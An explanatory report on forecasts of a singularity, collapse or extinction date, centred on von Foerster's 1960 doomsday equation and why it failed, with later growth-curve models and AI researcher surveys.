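# Predicting the date of a technological singularity or societal collapse

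## What is an end-date prediction?

An end-date prediction is a forecast that gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for an event that would end or transform the present order. The event is usually a technological singularity, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Forecasting methods vary widely. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population that goes to infinity in November 2026. A blog post from early 2026, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fits a similar curve to measures of AI progress and arrives at 18 July 2034. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median answer of 2042 to a question about machines that outdo people at every task, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580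 researchers* is based on the same survey.

These dates refer to different things. November 2026 is when a formula for world population stops giving a finite answer. July 2034 is when a curve fitted to a count of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour goes to infinity. The post used that count because it was the only one of its five measures that curved towards a finite date. The survey date is the year by which researchers, in aggregate, give a 50% chance that a certain kind of machine will be feasible.

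### Singularity, collapse and extinction

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast for earlier trends or human understanding to follow. This definition is too vague to check against a date. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes two more definite versions. In the weak version, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In the strong version, it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers the strong version because it avoids disputes over which threshold to use, since a quantity approaching infinity passes all of them. That is true inside the model, but Kendiukhov grants that physical limits rule out an actual infinity, and a real quantity could level off below the threshold someone cares about. The weak version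 describes something that could happen, but it requires an agreed measure of intelligence.

Without such a measure, people can disagree about whether the event is already here, and no observation would settle the question for both sides. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Six days later, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts thought otherwise.

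Surveys of AI researchers word their questions more carefully, but the predicted date still depends heavily on the wording. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Yet respondents in the 2024 survey put HLMI at 2042 and full automation at 2098, as Portfolio reports, and in the 2023 round Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found medians of 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, treats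 full automation as the later stage because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, the survey's definition requires only that such machines could be built. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the gap is unclear.

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of population, political order or economic complexity, though authors set different thresholds for it. These losses can occur separately: the Soviet state dissolved in 1991 with nearly all of its people alive, while the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population but most of its kingdoms survived. A prediction such as "Civilisation collapses by 2040" is therefore too vague to test, because it doesn't specify which quantity falls, by how much, how quickly, over what area and for how long. A testable version would be "World population drops by a quarter within twenty years and stays below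 its old level for another fifty", although nobody could confirm it until long after the event.

A numerical threshold can also be too low for the event it is meant to define. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Single hurricanes have cost more than US$100 billion. The threshold is reasonable for a study of risk, but predicting that the world will cross it by 2030 is not the same as predicting collapse. Deciding whether damage to democracy or privacy meets the threshold also requires judgement.

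Human extinction has the clearest test, although nobody would be alive to confirm it. Forecasters often combine it with other outcomes, which makes their predictions less clear. The median researcher in the 2024 survey gave a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so readers cannot work out the chance of extinction alone from that answer.

### Methods and reference classes

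Most end-date predictions rest on one of four kinds of reasoning. Curve extrapolation fits an equation to a growing quantity and follows it to the date at which it goes to infinity or crosses some level. Reasoning from age or birth order uses only how long a thing has lasted, or how many people were born before you, and assumes that you occupy no special place in the sequence. A base-rate forecast uses the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases. A model of society uses equations to describe population, resources, output and the links between them, and a computer runs it forward until one of these quantities collapses. Surveys collect forecasts from people who may have used any of these methods or none, so they are not a separate kind of reasoning.

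The term "reference class" has two meanings in this literature. In forecasting, it is a set of past cases, such as railway projects or empires, from which the forecaster takes a frequency. In the doomsday argument, which treats your position in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans will ever live, it is a set of observers among whom you count yourself as a random member. In this report, "reference class" means the set of cases, and "observer reference class" means the set of observers. A forecaster can defend a set of cases by showing that the projects had similar budgets or the states had similar armies. Such similarities do not settle whether the set of observers should include Neanderthals or be limited to people who have heard of the argument.

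### Growth curves and hazard rates

Suppose that a quantity N grows in proportion to its own size:

dN/dt = aN

The solution is exponential growth, N(t) = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the initial size. The percentage growth rate a and the doubling time, ln 2/a, are both constant. N eventually exceeds any given number, but it is finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. If it equals aN instead of a, then

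dN/dt = aN²

Dividing by N² and integrating gives 1/N₀ − 1/N = at, so N(t) = N₀/(1 − aN₀t). The denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(aN₀). N becomes infinite at that date, which is called the finite-time singularity. Going from N to 2N takes 1/(2aN), which is half the time left before the singularity when the doubling starts, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before it.

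The table starts both kinds of growth at size 1 and sets the constants so that the first doubling takes 50 years in each.

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Length of last doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached | Length of last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 50 | 50 years | 50 | 50 years |
| 4 | 100 | 50 years | 75 | 25 years |
| 8 | 150 | 50 years | 87.5 | 12.5 years |
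| 16 | 200 | 50 years | 93.75 | 6.25 years |
| 1,024 | 500 | 50 years | 99.9 | 36 days |
| Infinite | never | – | 100 | – |

The two columns are hard to tell apart for the first 50 years, and noisy data would make it harder. World population seems to have followed both patterns at different times. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted data going back to 10,000 BCE and found that population grew exponentially at first, with a time constant of 2,080 years (doubling about every 1,440 years), and then hyperbolically from around 1700.

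No population or machine can be infinite, so a quantity that is growing hyperbolically must stop doing so before the singularity. The predicted date is thus best read as the latest time by which the growth law must change. The equation does not indicate whether that change will be a collapse, a breakthrough or an uneventful levelling-off.

Kendiukhov derives a date from such an equation. He measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and supposes that human intelligence is 100 times the current machine level. While humans do the engineering, growth is exponential, and machines take about ten years to catch up. After that, machines design their own successors, the equation changes to dA/dt = kA², and A reaches infinity in another 2.2 years, about 12 years from the start. He offers this figure only as an illustration. He notes that a tenfold error in the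 human level would move the date by less than five years, but the estimates he cites for the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second. That range, more than eleven orders of magnitude, is alone enough to spread the date over about 57 years.

The predicted date depends even more on the form of the equation than on the numbers in it. If A grows at a rate proportional to Aⁿ, there is a singularity at a finite date for every n above 1, and that date moves later without limit as n falls towards 1. If the percentage growth rate of A rises only with the logarithm of A, growth is still faster than exponential, but there is no singularity at any finite date. Kendiukhov points out that today's growth rate cannot settle which law will hold, because any of them can match it with a suitable constant.

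Other methods use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the probability S of survival falls according to dS/dt = −hS, which is the exponential equation with the sign reversed, and the chance of lasting at least t years is exp(−ht). At a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, the median time to the end is 69 years, and the mean is 100 years. Something that has survived to year 500 faces the same risk in year 501 as it did in year 1, so no year stands out. IDM mentions a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. Spread over 75 years at a constant hazard, that is 0.04 per cent a year, with a median time to extinction of about 1,700 years. It would be unreasonable to assume a constant hazard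 from AI for that long, but the calculation shows how a person can take extinction this century seriously without having any date for it.

### The outside view

Base-rate forecasting has a better practical record than the other methods, though on more modest questions. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how the idea began. About fifty years earlier, he had been on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making, which the members guessed would take around two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The colleague had not used this information when he made his own guess of two years, and the book ended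 up taking eight.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's way of estimating the inside view, in which you look at the details of the task and imagine how the work will go. In the outside view, you ignore most of the details and look at how similar cases turned out. LessWrong's *Outside view* describes a smaller example, in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished on average one day before it. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman brought the idea to business readers in 2003, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for public works. The planner picks a class of comparable finished projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and corrects the new estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. The projects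 that have used it include the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail, according to jasoncollins.blog's *The outside view*.

Forecasters can draw on hundreds of finished railways, but Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, still find open questions about the method's validity and the range of cases it suits. A singularity or human extinction poses a more basic problem because there are no past cases. The forecaster has to borrow a class from elsewhere, such as earlier inventions, other species or past empires. Each class gives a different frequency, and there are no outcomes to show which class is right. Many societies have collapsed, so forecasts of collapse have a better basis, but none of those societies was a single economy spanning the whole planet.

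### What a median date means

A median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The other 50 per cent covers later dates and the possibility that the event never happens. If a researcher's median is 2042 and that year passes without HLMI, this alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because the researcher gave that outcome a 50 per cent chance.

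The years before and after the median can be spread unevenly. For the 2023 survey, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives a combined distribution for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that reaches 20 per cent in 2031, 50 per cent in 2047 and 80 per cent in 2110. The 30 percentage points before the median therefore span 16 years, and the 30 after it span 63. For full automation of labour, the 80 per cent point fell in 2843. Adamczewski advises against quoting the median alone and prefers to give two points, such as the 20 and 80 per cent years. The median also depends heavily on how the responses are processed. When he pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of the individual distributions instead of their mean, the 50 per cent year moved from 2047 to 2073.

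The predicted date also depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their median answer for 50 per cent was 20 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median answer was 30 per cent for 20 years ahead and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years.

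## How did a 1960 paper reach 13 November 2026?

The date comes from *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960). They fitted an equation to estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and found that the population it gave became infinite late in 2026. The article's subtitle made the prediction conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two millennia. Von Foerster was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students, and all three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

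### The coalition argument

The authors began with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and faces no hazards. Each member produces γ offspring per unit of time and dies at a rate θ, which is one divided by the average lifespan. The population N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = (γ − θ)N = aN

The authors called a the "productivity" of the individual. If it is constant, growth is exponential.

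Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as population grows, because crowding increases competition for food and helps predators. The simplest version, *a* = a₀ − a₁N, produces the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off when N reaches a₀/a₁. This curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in Petri dishes reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his students thought that humans might be an exception because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete, and the authors compared this to a many-player game in which one player's gain is roughly another's loss. People can form coalitions instead. If these grow to include everyone, humanity becomes a single player whose only opponent is nature, and each new member can make the coalition more effective. As evidence, the authors cited the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. Futility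 Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the same loop in terms of inventions: technology supports larger crowds, which include more inventors, who create more technology.

To express this, the authors let productivity rise with population:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), which is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite, which the authors called "doomsday". The exponent k controls how steeply the curve rises, and K is the constant (k/a₀)^k.

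The coalition argument makes this equation plausible but doesn't establish it. Productivity is births minus deaths, so cooperation could raise it either by keeping more people alive or by leading them to have more children. The authors did not separate the two effects. The difference matters because the death rate cannot fall below zero, which limits how much falling mortality can raise productivity.

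### Fitting the curve

The authors found 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding figures that seemed to be copies of one another. They then used least squares, a method that chooses the constants that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The results were:

| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| Doomsday, t₀ | AD 2026.87 ± 5.50 years |
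| Scale, K | (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ |
| Exponent, k | 0.990 ± 0.009 |

The typical gap between the estimates and the curve was about 7 per cent. The authors had introduced productivity as "a weak function of N", but because k is so close to 1, productivity is nearly proportional to N, and a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate.

The paper's equation 8 gives the time the population needs to double:

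doubling time = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t)

With k = 0.990, the first factor is 0.50, so each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. Starting from 1960, the next three doublings should take 34, 17 and 8 years. A digitised copy of the paper has 0.445 for the first factor, which cannot be right for the fitted curve because equation 8 gives 0.445 only if k is about 1.18.

The authors claimed that the date was becoming easier to predict. They wrote that, with the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about ten years, and they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. That percentage measures calendar time, which is misleading for this curve because the formula gives fewer than five population doublings between the time of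 Christ and 1958, but infinitely many between 1958 and doomsday.

### From a year to a day

A t₀ of 2026.87 falls 317.6 days into the year, on 14 November. The authors rounded t₀ to two decimal places, so the unrounded value could fall anywhere from 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek", and Yakovenko, whose later fit to the population record puts the singularity in 2030, describes the choice of day as a joke.

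The fit is too imprecise to predict the day, or even the year. Its margin of 5.5 years on either side covers May 2021 to May 2032, about 4,000 days. The paper does not specify what kind of margin this is. If it is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance that the predicted day is correct is about 1 in 5,000, and the chance that the singularity falls in 2026 is about 7 per cent.

Even this margin holds only if the equation has the right form and population keeps following it. Different pairs of constants also fit the data, because a later doomsday with a larger k produces a similar curve over the years already observed. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to try t₀ = 2100 with k = 1.17, which by eye also fits reasonably well. Using data up to 2000, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried doomsdays of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and Yakovenko reports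 that the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette preferred 2052 ± 10, which came from a more elaborate equation that they also applied to economic data.

### Critics and the count

The article drew letters from mathematicians and demographers, some of whom called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to an essay by the historian Alan MacEachern that SciTechDaily (2026) reposted. *Science* printed the letters in 1961, along with replies defending the mathematics. The replies carried all three authors' names, but in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* MacEachern found from von Foerster's papers that von Foerster wrote them alone.

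One objection was that the doubling time in the formula shrinks to zero, while a human pregnancy takes nine months. *Science* returned to this point in an October 2026 article, which The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes. By the fitted formula, the doubling time falls to nine months in May 2025, when the population would be about 120 billion. For the population to double in that time, every woman and girl on Earth would have to bear twins at once. The formula therefore had to fail before doomsday, but this objection rules out only the last year and a half of the curve and leaves open a population of 27 billion in 2020.

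Harold Dorn, a population statistician, criticized the 1960 paper in *Science* in 1962. The Week reports that he expected events to prove its prediction unreliable faster than any earlier one. The authors replied that April in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection in this sense works out what would happen if a trend continued, while a forecast also claims that the trend will continue.

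Dorn correctly predicted that the formula would fail but misjudged how soon. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population, rounded from United Nations and World Bank estimates, which can differ from each other by about 0.1 billion. The last column shows the annual growth rate the formula requires at each date, k/(t₀ − t).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
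|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 25.6% |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*: the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. In the table, the actual population was more than a tenth above the formula in 1975 and about 7 per cent above it in 1987. MacEachern writes that in the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than most demographers' projections.

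Sources disagree about when the population fell behind the formula. MacEachern says around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The disagreement is small. In late 1993 the formula and the best estimates both gave about 5.6 billion, and they differed by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. By 2000 the formula was about 0.8 billion too high, and the error then grew very quickly.

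### Why the formula worked for so long and then failed

The growth rate peaked around 1963, only a few years after the paper appeared, and began to fall about thirty years before the population dropped below the curve. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, on the Slovene site 24ur, reports that Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, told *Popular Science* that von Foerster's picture was correct at exactly the moment when it stopped being correct. Cohen added that nobody could have known this at the time.

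The percentage growth rate, which should have kept rising under the theory, stopped rising around 1967, but the population stayed ahead of the formula until about 1993. Between 1960 and 1975 the population grew by about 2 per cent a year, while the formula required only 1.7 per cent, so it built up a lead. Between 1975 and 1993 it grew by about 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.3 per cent, and the lead disappeared. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1987 would therefore have seen a successful prediction. Some later accounts confuse the two dates. ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), from Czech Television, dates the start of the slowdown in growth itself to 1993.

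The usual explanation for the peak is the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Deaths fall first, as better medicine, sanitation and food supplies keep more children alive. Parents still have large families, so population growth accelerates. Births fall later, and growth slows. Vesti.bg's *Проучване от 1960 г* (2026) reports that many experts now think von Foerster missed that growth was accelerating because more children survived, not because people had more of them. The most common explanations for the fall in births, according to ČT24, are family planning, women's education, access to contraception, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, since parents no longer needed extra births to be sure that some children would survive.

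Falling mortality can make population growth look hyperbolic for a while, which explains the good fit, but the growth rate can never exceed the birth rate, which explains why the fit ended. In 1960 the world's annual births equalled between 3 and 4 per cent of its population. Soon after 2000 the formula requires growth of more than 4 per cent a year, which would have been impossible at the 1960 birth rate even if nobody had died. The birth rate would have had to rise for the curve to continue, but it fell by about half.

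The coalition argument was partly right, since cooperation and technology did feed a much larger population. But the authors wrongly assumed that a society able to support more children would have more. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, identifies the same failure, arguing that population growth stopped keeping up with technology, so the feedback loop between them stopped accelerating.

### Yakovenko's re-fit

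Yakovenko repeated the exercise with his longer record, which ends in 2023, and plotted the inverse of population, 1/N. If k = 1, then 1/N = (t₀ − t)/K, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity date, t₀.

The line is nearly straight from about 1800 to 2000, and it points to zero in 2030, close to the 1960 result. Before about 1700 it is only a quarter as steep. Von Foerster's group fitted one curve to the whole period since the time of Christ, but it matches the early centuries poorly. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the year zero, whereas Yakovenko's curve for the earlier period gives about 190 million and Johansen and Sornette put the figure near 300 million. The subtitle refers to growth over "the last two millenia", but the formula mostly describes the last two or three centuries. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700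 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and he supports this by showing that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Both could have risen with industrial output, so the correlation does not show that fossil fuels caused the population growth.

After 2000 the points rise above the straight line and no longer head for zero. Yakovenko replaces the line with a curve that bends away before reaching the axis:

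1/N = √((t₀ − t)² + τ²)/K

Far from t₀, this nearly matches the hyperbola. Near t₀, the constant τ, which he fits at 32 years, keeps N finite. The model therefore gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of a singularity, followed by a decline to 5.82 billion in 2062.

The decline comes from the choice of equation, which uses no data on births or deaths. The curve is symmetrical about t₀, so the population has to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before. The physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the singularity in a different way, so that population levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it requires growth in absolute numbers to peak at t₀, and that growth had already peaked by about 2000. But the present population, about 8.3 billion according to the 24ur article, is already higher than the peak in his own version. Part of the difference may arise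 because he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The United Nations expects a much later and higher peak, which Vesti.bg gives as 10.3 billion in 2084.

### Forecast or warning?

The last part of the 1960 paper is about how to prevent doomsday. The authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control system that would hold the population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. A constant population needs a birth rate equal to the death rate. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, this meant halving the 1960 birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. The paper mentions measures that others had suggested, including taxes on larger families. It also mentions sending people into space, though the authors regretted that these people could not be allowed to return.

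There are other signs of humour. The authors ran the formula backwards and calculated that the first human, a "hypothetical Adam", lived about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. Von Foerster had trained as a magician. MacEachern found that an earlier draft had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to "be squeezed". When *Science* sent von Foerster a joke letter about the article, he took it seriously and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he had to rewrite when he learned the truth just before publication.

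MacEachern leaves open what von Foerster intended, partly because von Foerster never wrote about population again. But the archive suggests what kind of control he had in mind. In November 1960, a woman in Nova Scotia who was pregnant again in middle age wrote to him that women had no real choice about how many children they bore. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had to support women's control over their bodies. MacEachern found no sign in his writings that he favoured coercion.

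The paper is best read as a warning about a trend, with an exact date added to attract attention. Many readers missed the condition in the subtitle. The headline of Science News' 1960 article, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*, omitted it. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited the article to a Canadian parliamentary committee as a reason farmers needed pesticides. In 1971 the article appeared in a United States Supreme Court case on abortion, as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to want more people.

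MacEachern argues that the population fell behind the formula because the world began to do what the authors had recommended. The birth rate today is slightly less than half the 1960 rate, which is close to what they recommended, but that does not show that their warning had an effect. The causes that ČT24 lists, such as schooling, city life and child survival, are mostly things that people and governments wanted for other reasons. The population also kept growing after the birth rate halved, because the death rate fell too. Calling the date a warning doesn't make the theory behind it correct. The authors proposed that growth per person rises with population, but it has been falling since the 1960s while the population has more than doubled.

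### The day itself

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a two-day meeting for the occasion. According to its announcement, *Doomsday Conference*, the meeting would discuss both the value of such predictions and the nonsense in them. *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that many attendees laughed at the prediction.

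Some coverage got the mathematics wrong. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), summarising an article in *Ars Technica*, described the model as exponential growth. Exponential growth of 2 per cent a year from 3 billion people in 1960 would have produced about 11 billion by November 2026, not the infinite population given by the doomsday equation. The actual population on 13 November was about 8.3 billion, which the equation had predicted for 2004.

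## What dates do economic growth and long-run history give?

World output stayed close to hyperbolic growth for longer than population did, so later forecasters applied the mathematics of the doomsday equation to output. Their best-known results are 2052, give or take ten years, and a median of 2047. Another method is to look for sudden jumps in the growth rate. A third is to list major events since the Big Bang and extrapolate the shrinking gaps between them.

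### People, ideas and output

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth in 1993, which Johansen and Sornette summarise in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Output Y depends on technology A and on the size of the workforce, which is proportional to the population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the workforce alone less than doubles output, since the extra workers share the same land. Any surplus goes into supporting more people, which keeps income per person at a subsistence level ȳ:

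Y/L = ȳ

A larger population has more ideas and builds on the ideas it already has, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

dA/dt = BLA

With income stuck at ȳ, population can grow only when technology does. Eliminating Y and A gives

dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)BL²

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 1, close to the 0.990 that von Foerster's group found. Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back to 1 million BCE and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. The model also predicts that when regions were cut off from one another, the more populous ones advanced faster. This fits the technological ranking of the regions, from Eurasia-Africa at the top to the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

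*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) drops the assumption of constant income, which fails for the last two centuries, when people became much richer. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that 231 million people in the year 1 produced about $444 each, $44 more than the $400 needed for subsistence. Between then and 1973, this surplus per person grew hyperbolically alongside population, so world output rose roughly with the square of population. If population follows 1/(t₀ − t), output therefore follows 1/(t₀ − t)².

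The date depends heavily on the choice of exponent. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, fitted a hyperbola with an exponent of 1 to Maddison's output figures, and his constants make output infinite in 1979. His constants for population give 2044. Nielsen was not trying to date a singularity, and he thinks both series began to diverge from their hyperbolas around 1950. Still, his output curve shows that a hyperbola can fit two thousand years of data well and give the wrong date.

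### Johansen and Sornette's oscillations

When Johansen and Sornette let a simple power law choose its own date, it gave 2078 for world population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the S&P index. They considered these dates unreliable because many different curves fitted almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added a wave to the curve:

p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β + C(t_c − t)^β cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

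Here t_c is the date of the singularity. The wave repeats in the logarithm of the time left until t_c, so each swing lasts a little over a third as long as the one before. These "log-periodic" waves appear in some physical systems close to a breaking point, such as materials about to fail, and the two physicists had also reported them in share prices before crashes.

The best fit to the population data gave 2056 and the second-best gave 2079. The figure of 2052 ± 10 comes from repeating the fit on eight versions of the data, most of them made by removing up to three points from one end. Seven versions gave similar dates. The version ending in 1970 gave a different date, and the range excludes it. The ten-year margin therefore mostly reflects how much the date changes when a few points are removed. It doesn't include the chance that the equation is wrong, and a forecaster using the method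 in 1970 would have got a different date.

The wave cut the typical error to about a quarter but added three adjustable constants to a curve with few data points. For the Dow Jones index, which had about 2,500 monthly values, the authors used a still more flexible equation. They discarded most of the fits because the constants fell outside the ranges they considered reasonable, based partly on earlier crashes. The best of the remaining five gave 2053.

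That curve also gave nearer-term predictions for the Dow Jones, of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, several years late. To match the curve, it then had to reach two and a half times that level by 2026.

Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that population, world output and share prices all gave about the same date. The agreement between population and output is weaker evidence than it looks. Their output series came from the economist Brad De Long, who calculated early output from population estimates, so for most of history the two series are largely the same data.

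### Roodman's stochastic model

The economist David Roodman used a similar output series but allowed for the randomness of history. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a world product of $1.6 billion. The series ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. A power law fits it well:

Y = K/(2047 − t)^k

His values for this curve give a k of about 1.8, close to the 2 that follows from squaring a population hyperbola. On the curve, world product rises about sixtyfold each time the number of years remaining falls by a factor of ten, and it reaches $500 trillion in 2037.

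Roodman then built a stochastic model, in which random shocks push growth up or down at every moment and their effects carry forward. He ran it 10,000 times from the starting value in 10,000 BCE, and actual history stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. Small early differences had large effects, so that one simulated economy went to infinity before 3000 BCE while others had not by 5000 CE. The median date for reaching infinity was 1527 for paths starting in 10,000 BCE. For paths starting from the actual output of 2019, it was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

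He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion to infinity possible but not inevitable, but the model put the chance of avoiding one at 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure shows how little the model's probabilities mean outside its assumptions, since they account for random shocks and uncertainty about the fitted constants but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next actual value fell among the simulated ones. If the equation were right, the actual values should have been spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. The values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the equation predicted from earlier history. The four values since 1990 were at low percentiles.

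The power law requires an annual growth rate of k/(2047 − t), which is about 3.8 per cent in 2000, 6.4 per cent in 2019 and 8.5 per cent in 2026. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew by 3.7 per cent a year. Growth was therefore close to the required rate at the start of the period, but fell short later because it did not accelerate. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on doubling times, dates the same change slightly earlier. By its figures, the doubling time of world output fell from a thousand years to 15 by 1975, then rose to 20 and above.

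*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives a median of 2047, the same as Roodman's estimate six years earlier. He now presents this date as an outside view, to set against the more common inside view that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up with richer ones. The outside view is useful because it shows that constant growth is historically unusual. But it draws on a single history, and the slowdown that the inside view explains is visible in the last few data points.

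It is also unclear how much the early data can support. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one growth modeler wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a series of steps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed that the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then switches to a much faster exponential rate. His preferred fit gives these modes:

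| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

The first row measures the size of the largest animal brains, not an economy. Hanson included it for comparison because brains had to grow before humans could have an economy.

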